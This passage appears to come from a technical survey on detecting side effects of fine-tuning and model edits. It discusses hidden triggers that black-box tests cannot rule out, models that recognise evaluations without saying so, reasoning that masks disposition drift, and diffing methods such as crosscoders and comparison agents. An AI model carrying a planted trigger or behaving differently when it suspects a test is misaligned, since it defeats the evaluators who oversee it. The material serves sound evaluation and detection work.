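In every test so far, the tester first chooses how to transform the prompts and what to compare in the replies. A side effect that those choices don't cover goes unnoticed, however many prompts the tester runs.

### Rare triggers

Suppose a fine-tuned model g behaves exactly like the original f unless the prompt contains a particular ten-word phrase. On any set of prompts without that phrase, the two models give the same replies, just as they would if g had no trigger, so the tester can't tell whether it has one. Because a black-box test uses only a model's replies, it can prove that a trigger exists by finding it, but it can never prove that none exists.

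Random sampling can put an upper bound on how common a trigger is, but by the 3/n rule, rare triggers require large samples. If one in 100,000 user prompts contains the trigger, the tester needs about 300,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of including one. A service that answers ten million prompts a day would receive the trigger about 100 times a day. Rarity in ordinary use doesn't protect against someone who planted the trigger, because that person can type it at will.

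The best way to find triggers that fixed relations miss is to use what the tester knows about the intervention. Accidental triggers often come from the training data, as the Python templates and fishing trips did in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments. A tester without the training data can examine the model's activations instead, but this may also miss a trigger if none of the text used sets it off.

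### Qualities that no relation mentions

Suppose the hospital's fine-tuned model still quotes the right dose from a leaflet, both in plain prompts and in a role-play, but no longer advises the patient to check with a pharmacist. A relation that compares only the dose would still pass every time.

A partial remedy is to record several simple measures for every reply, such as its length and whether it contains a warning. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared a Qwen model with a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The fine-tuned model's average reply was 68 tokens, down from 496, which a length count would have caught. But these measures cover only the qualities someone thought to include.

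### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, and artificial prompts can make tests easy to recognize. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

Searching replies for such remarks is a poor safeguard. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute comparison of two older Claude models. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned a test unprompted in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

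In the activations of six open models, Heidari and colleagues found a direction that separated benchmark prompts from real user conversations, although at least 93.9% of the models' replies showed no sign of recognizing a test. This separation does not establish that the models recognized the tests, because a model can mistake a benchmark question for an ordinary request.

Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its reply whenever it believed it was being tested, without discussing this in its reasoning. This gave them a label for each prompt. They then tried three families of methods for reading the belief from activations, but none consistently beat chance.

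The symbol appeared in 99.7% of replies to MMLU questions but 5.0% of replies to the harmful requests in HarmBench. When a system prompt told the model it was being evaluated, the HarmBench figure rose to 94.3%. A role-play framing could also change whether a model suspects a test, and the tester might then attribute the effect of that suspicion to the role.

A tester can check this suspicion with a relation that runs the same prompt with a statement that it is a test, with a statement that it comes from a real user, and with neither. The model should answer all three versions or refuse all three. This is the best available response to the problem, but the statement may not change whether the model treats the prompt as a test, so prompts taken from real use are still valuable.

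Comparing f with g removes the problem only if both models recognize tests equally often. Heidari and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning raised the share of Olmo 3 7B's replies that showed some sign of recognizing a test from 0.5% to 3.7%. An intervention can therefore change how a model responds to being tested as well as the behavior the test measures.

It is unclear how much a model's recognition of a test distorts results in practice. Donnelly and colleagues cite studies in which it changed safety-related behavior, but also one in which adding or removing remarks about a test barely affected the answers of open reasoning models.

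### Changes that reasoning hides

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found a blind spot that no rewording of the prompts would reveal. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. He then asked questions about self-interest and human oversight, each in six paraphrases, and checked that two samples of the same model showed no difference.

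With reasoning on, a model trained on advice that was 75% harmful was indistinguishable from one trained only on correct advice, but a difference appeared at 90%. With reasoning off, the answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew, and so did readings of the model's activations in the default setting. A few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of the change, and even meaningless filler in its place seemed to hide some of it.

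Kaplan also checked for test recognition and found no less drift on the questions that looked most like tests than on the others. The practical way to address his main result is to run each relation with reasoning on and off, for both f and g.

### Training on the same transformations

Consistency training teaches a model to satisfy a metamorphic relation. In the version that Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, call BCT, the original model f answers a plain prompt x. The developer then trains the model to give that same answer to a wrapped prompt Tx, so that

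g(Tx) ≈ f(x).

A second version, ACT, trains the model so that its activations on the wrapped prompt match those on the plain one, over the final tokens that both prompts share.

BCT cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's compliance rate from 67.8% to 2.9% on one set of harmful requests with wrappers such as role-play. It also made the model refuse more harmless requests that looked dangerous. Averaged over two benchmarks of each kind, the BCT model complied with 5.7% of harmful requests and answered 75.5% of harmless ones, while the ACT model complied with 38.1% and answered 88.3%.

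After this training, the developer can check whether the improvement carries over to new types of wrapper only by testing with types held out of training. Irpan and colleagues tested on a mix of wrappers from training and new ones, so the 2.9% does not measure resistance to new wrappers alone. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) used 100 harmful requests for training and 100 different ones for testing, all rewritten in the same format, so it did not test new kinds of transformation.

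Irpan and colleagues also warn that consistency training can make a model consistently unsafe. An invariance relation misses this fault because it checks only whether the model's behavior stays the same across versions of a prompt, not whether that behavior is safe. The researchers avoided the problem by training only on prompts whose plain versions the model already refused.

A model could also learn to ignore too much of the prompt. The tester should therefore include directional relations, in which the added text should change the answer. For example, adding "use the children's leaflet" should change the quoted dose.

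### Proposing differences and checking them

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, look for differences without choosing a relation first. Their pipeline has three stages:

1. It groups prompts by meaning, and both models answer the same prompts with the same sampling settings.
2. For each group, GPT-5 reads 20 replies from each model and writes a hypothesis about how they differ. A second model, Qwen3-Next 80B, then reads the hypothesis and replies to prompts that GPT-5 did not see. Without knowing which model wrote each reply, it rates from 0 to 100 how well the reply fits the description of the original model.
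3. GPT-5 summarizes the validated hypotheses as a list of themes.

They score each hypothesis by its AUC, the probability that a random reply from the original model gets a higher rating than a random reply from the changed one. A useless hypothesis scores about 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. A hypothesis counts as validated if its AUC is significantly above 0.5 after false-discovery control.

To test whether the pipeline recovers known differences, the researchers added an instruction giving a copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite a persona, such as an interest in art or a desire for power. They planted each of 36 personas four times and searched for it using prompts about the other 35. In every run, at least one validated hypothesis matched the planted persona, and on average 65% of the prompt groups produced a match. The rate for individual personas ranged from 10% to 88%. Opposition to LGBTQ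 rights was the hardest to recover, probably because the model tended not to express it.

A judge model determined what counted as a match. It agreed with two human raters on 77% and 83% of a sample, and the raters agreed with each other on 77%. The test was still fairly easy, because a persona can affect almost every reply and one match in 35 attempts counted as success.

### Audits of distillation, ROME and unlearning

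Pope and colleagues then audited three real interventions with three sets of prompts: Persona (statements about values and traits), BOLD (the openings of Wikipedia sentences), and TruthfulQA. The table gives the average number of validated differences over three runs.

| Intervention | Persona (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
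| Ten ROME edits to Llama 3 8B | 41.0 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Making Llama 2 7B forget Harry Potter | 0 | 10.0 | 0.7 |

The model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 reasoned step by step, stayed on the subject and more often described itself as an AI. A comparison of yes-or-no answers would miss some of these changes. On statements expressing narcissism, the probability of agreement changed by only 0.04, but the hypothesis about how the replies differed had an AUC of 0.90.

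The ROME result is the most relevant to model edits. One of the ten edits made Tirana, the capital of Albania, the city where Abel Seyler lived when he died. On the standard measures, the edits scored 98.3% for both reliability and generality and 80.3% for locality. Yet the edited model repeatedly brought up politics in Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and often recast actors as exiles or political prisoners. It also turned questions about personality into clinical questionnaires and more readily justified deception.

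Pope and colleagues suggest that the political drift spilled over from edits such as the one about Tirana. Repeating the audit with edits about other places would test this explanation. On the Persona statements, the average probability of agreement changed by only about 0.015, so scores based on single answers showed almost no sign of the drift.

After unlearning, the model left more BOLD sentences unfinished, gave vaguer completions and made more factual errors. None of the validated hypotheses mentioned Harry Potter. The zero on Persona is some evidence that the pipeline does not report spurious differences, though comparing a model with itself would be a cleaner check.

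The number of validated differences also depends on the model that rates the replies. The ROME audit produced an average of 29.3 across the prompt sets with Qwen as the rater, but 14.0 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A hypothesis that makes several claims can also be validated when some of them are wrong, as long as the whole description helps to tell the models apart.

Rare side effects are likely to escape. Suppose a side effect appears in a share p of the changed model's replies, the rater always recognizes it, and the remaining replies look like the original model's. Then

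AUC = p · 1 + (1 − p) · ½ = ½ + p/2.

In the unlearning audit on BOLD, the weakest validated hypotheses had an AUC of about 0.57, which corresponds to p ≈ 14%, even with 400 ratings per hypothesis. In the work of Dubiński and colleagues, only 0.41% of replies were still misaligned after extra chat training, far too few for this pipeline to detect.

### Comparing internal features

A tester with access to activations can also look for changes on text where the replies reveal nothing. Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, run ordinary web text or chat logs through both models and train a network called a crosscoder on the paired activations. It compresses the activations of f and g into a single list of features z, almost all of them zero, and then reconstructs each model's activations:

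â_f = zD_f and â_g = zD_g.

Each row of the matrices D_f and D_g belongs to one feature. If a feature's row is much smaller in D_g than in D_f, the intervention has weakened that feature. A language model describes the feature from the texts that activate it most, and the method, MNEME, maps the descriptions to subjects such as chemistry or religion.

Kassem and colleagues tested MNEME on three models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge. It was 92% to 98% accurate at predicting which MMLU subjects the unlearning had affected. For a Qwen model trained on insecure code, 91.5% of the subjects that MNEME flagged on a harder version of MMLU had been affected, but it found only 63.0% of the affected subjects.

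The results on harmful behavior are harder to interpret. For emergent misalignment, MNEME's accuracy and the share of side effects it found were both 68.2%, and it raised no false alarms. These figures are consistent only if every test case was a real side effect, so a method that flagged everything would have scored 100%. For ordinary instruction tuning, MNEME scored 92.9%, slightly below the 94.1% GPT-4o scored by guessing from the kind of training.

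The crosscoder also needs about 200 million tokens of text for each pair of models, and its findings are correlations. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) applies the approach to models with different architectures and recommends it as a first step before rigorous validation. Comparing the probabilities that each model assigns to the next token takes fewer resources. *Diff Mining* (2026) reports that differences in these probabilities can reveal what fine-tuning changed, even on unrelated text.

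### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Sometimes a simple subtraction is enough. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text through a model before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions j, they averaged the difference between the activations in a middle layer:

δ_j = average of (h_j after fine-tuning − h_j before).

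They then translated δ_j into related words and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to see what the model would write. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary". With δ_j added, that model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with baking instructions.

An agent based on GPT-5 used these results to guess the purpose of the fine-tuning. With five further prompts, it identified the broad purpose for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models. An agent that saw only the models' replies identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The traces were much less informative about details, since the first agent earned one of the top two grades for only 30% of the models.

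These traces themselves appear to be a side effect. When Minder and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned models' activations along δ_j with the original model's, two of the three models predicted ordinary text better. In the third, the effect was no larger than when they replaced activations along comparison directions.

Mixing unrelated text into the training data removes most of the trace. With one unrelated text added for each training document, no agent averaged a grade above 2 out of 5. Slocum and colleagues used the same ratio to insert false facts, so a tester could easily miss the trace of an intervention that worked. Broad chat training also left little or no trace.

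### Agents that compare two models

An agent can write new prompts as it learns about the models instead of working through a fixed set. Researchers at Google DeepMind gave an agent up to ten turns to find a consistent difference between two models or report that there was none. The agent could request up to five replies at a time from each model, and the researchers repeated each comparison from 50 starting points. The agent rarely reported a difference between two identical models.

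The researchers then planted behaviors that appeared only under certain conditions. One model answered in French when the prompt had fewer than 30 words. An agent reported that it did so for prompts of up to about 175 characters, which is close to the planted rule. Agents were generally better at identifying the behavior than the condition that triggered it. For subtle changes, such as replies about 10% longer, agents that saw both models almost always did better than agents that saw only one.

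Another model with a planted behavior switched to British English when the prompt contained a spelling mistake, but none of the 50 starting prompts had one. In a sample report from that test, the agent missed both the condition and the behavior, and instead described an unrelated difference in how the models answered "Are you Gemini?". An ordinary transformation that adds typos would have triggered the switch, but the tester would have had to compare the spelling of the replies to detect it.

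Agents can also miss a behavior because they never ask a question that brings it out. The DeepMind agents and the methods tested by Kempf and colleagues both failed on a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that the user is a woman. They mostly found that its replies had become shorter and plainer. Kempf and colleagues found that the model never stated the assumption in its replies to their 1,000 real user prompts. A tester who suspected the assumption could ask the original and trained models what to wear to a wedding.

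### Cost, access and false alarms

| Method | Access needed | Main cost | False alarms | Changes it finds best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed metamorphic relations | Replies; saved ones can stand in for the old model | Writing and checking the relations | Measurable by running f twice | Specified changes, including rare ones that a transformation brings out |
| Pipeline of Pope and colleagues | Replies from both models | About $15 to $20 per intervention for hypotheses and ratings, plus tens of thousands of short replies | Limited by false-discovery control | Differences common within a group of prompts |
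| Agents that compare models | Replies to new prompts from both models | Many short investigations | Rare on identical models | Differences that depend on a condition |
| MNEME | Activations of both models | About 200 million tokens and a new crosscoder per pair | Unclear, because some tests had no unaffected cases | Subjects that became stronger or weaker |
| Activation differences | Activations of both models | 10,000 text samples, plus an agent to interpret the results | Depend on the agent's interpretation | The subject of narrow fine-tuning |

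Fixed relations are the natural choice for a release check because the tester can repeat them with little effort and knows what a failure means. The search methods are more useful after a new kind of intervention, when nobody knows which side effects to expect. A customer who can query both versions of a hosted model can use any of the first three methods, but the last two require access to the weights.

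### Turning a discovery into a fixed relation

A discovered difference is most useful if the tester can check for it in later versions without repeating the search. For the ROME edits about Albania and other places, the steps could be:

1. Reduce the hypothesis to one claim, such as that the edited model brings Soviet or Albanian politics into descriptions of actors.
2. Write a function q that equals 1 if a reply mentions any of the relevant countries and 0 otherwise.
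3. Collect new prompts about actors with no connection to those countries. The old prompts helped to select the hypothesis, so they probably exaggerate the effect.
4. Confirm the difference between f and g on the new prompts, with and without transformations.
5. Save the prompts and require every later version v to satisfy the relation below.

average of q(v(Tx)) − average of q(f(Tx)) ≤ m

Here m is the largest acceptable increase, which the tester sets in advance using repeated runs of f.

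Simple code can often test a hypothesis in place of the model that originally judged it. Kempf and colleagues found that a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite used more tables than the stable version. A text search confirmed this, finding tables in 13.9% of the preview's replies and 0.7% of the stable version's. A developer could run the same search on every release with almost no compute.

The relation for the ROME edits would be of little use for an edit about a different subject, but the tester can generalize it to require that the inserted answer and closely related words not become more common in replies to unrelated prompts. For the Darrieux edit, the tester would count how often "English", "England" or "London" appears in replies about other French actors, both with plain prompts and after an earlier turn that mentions Darrieux.
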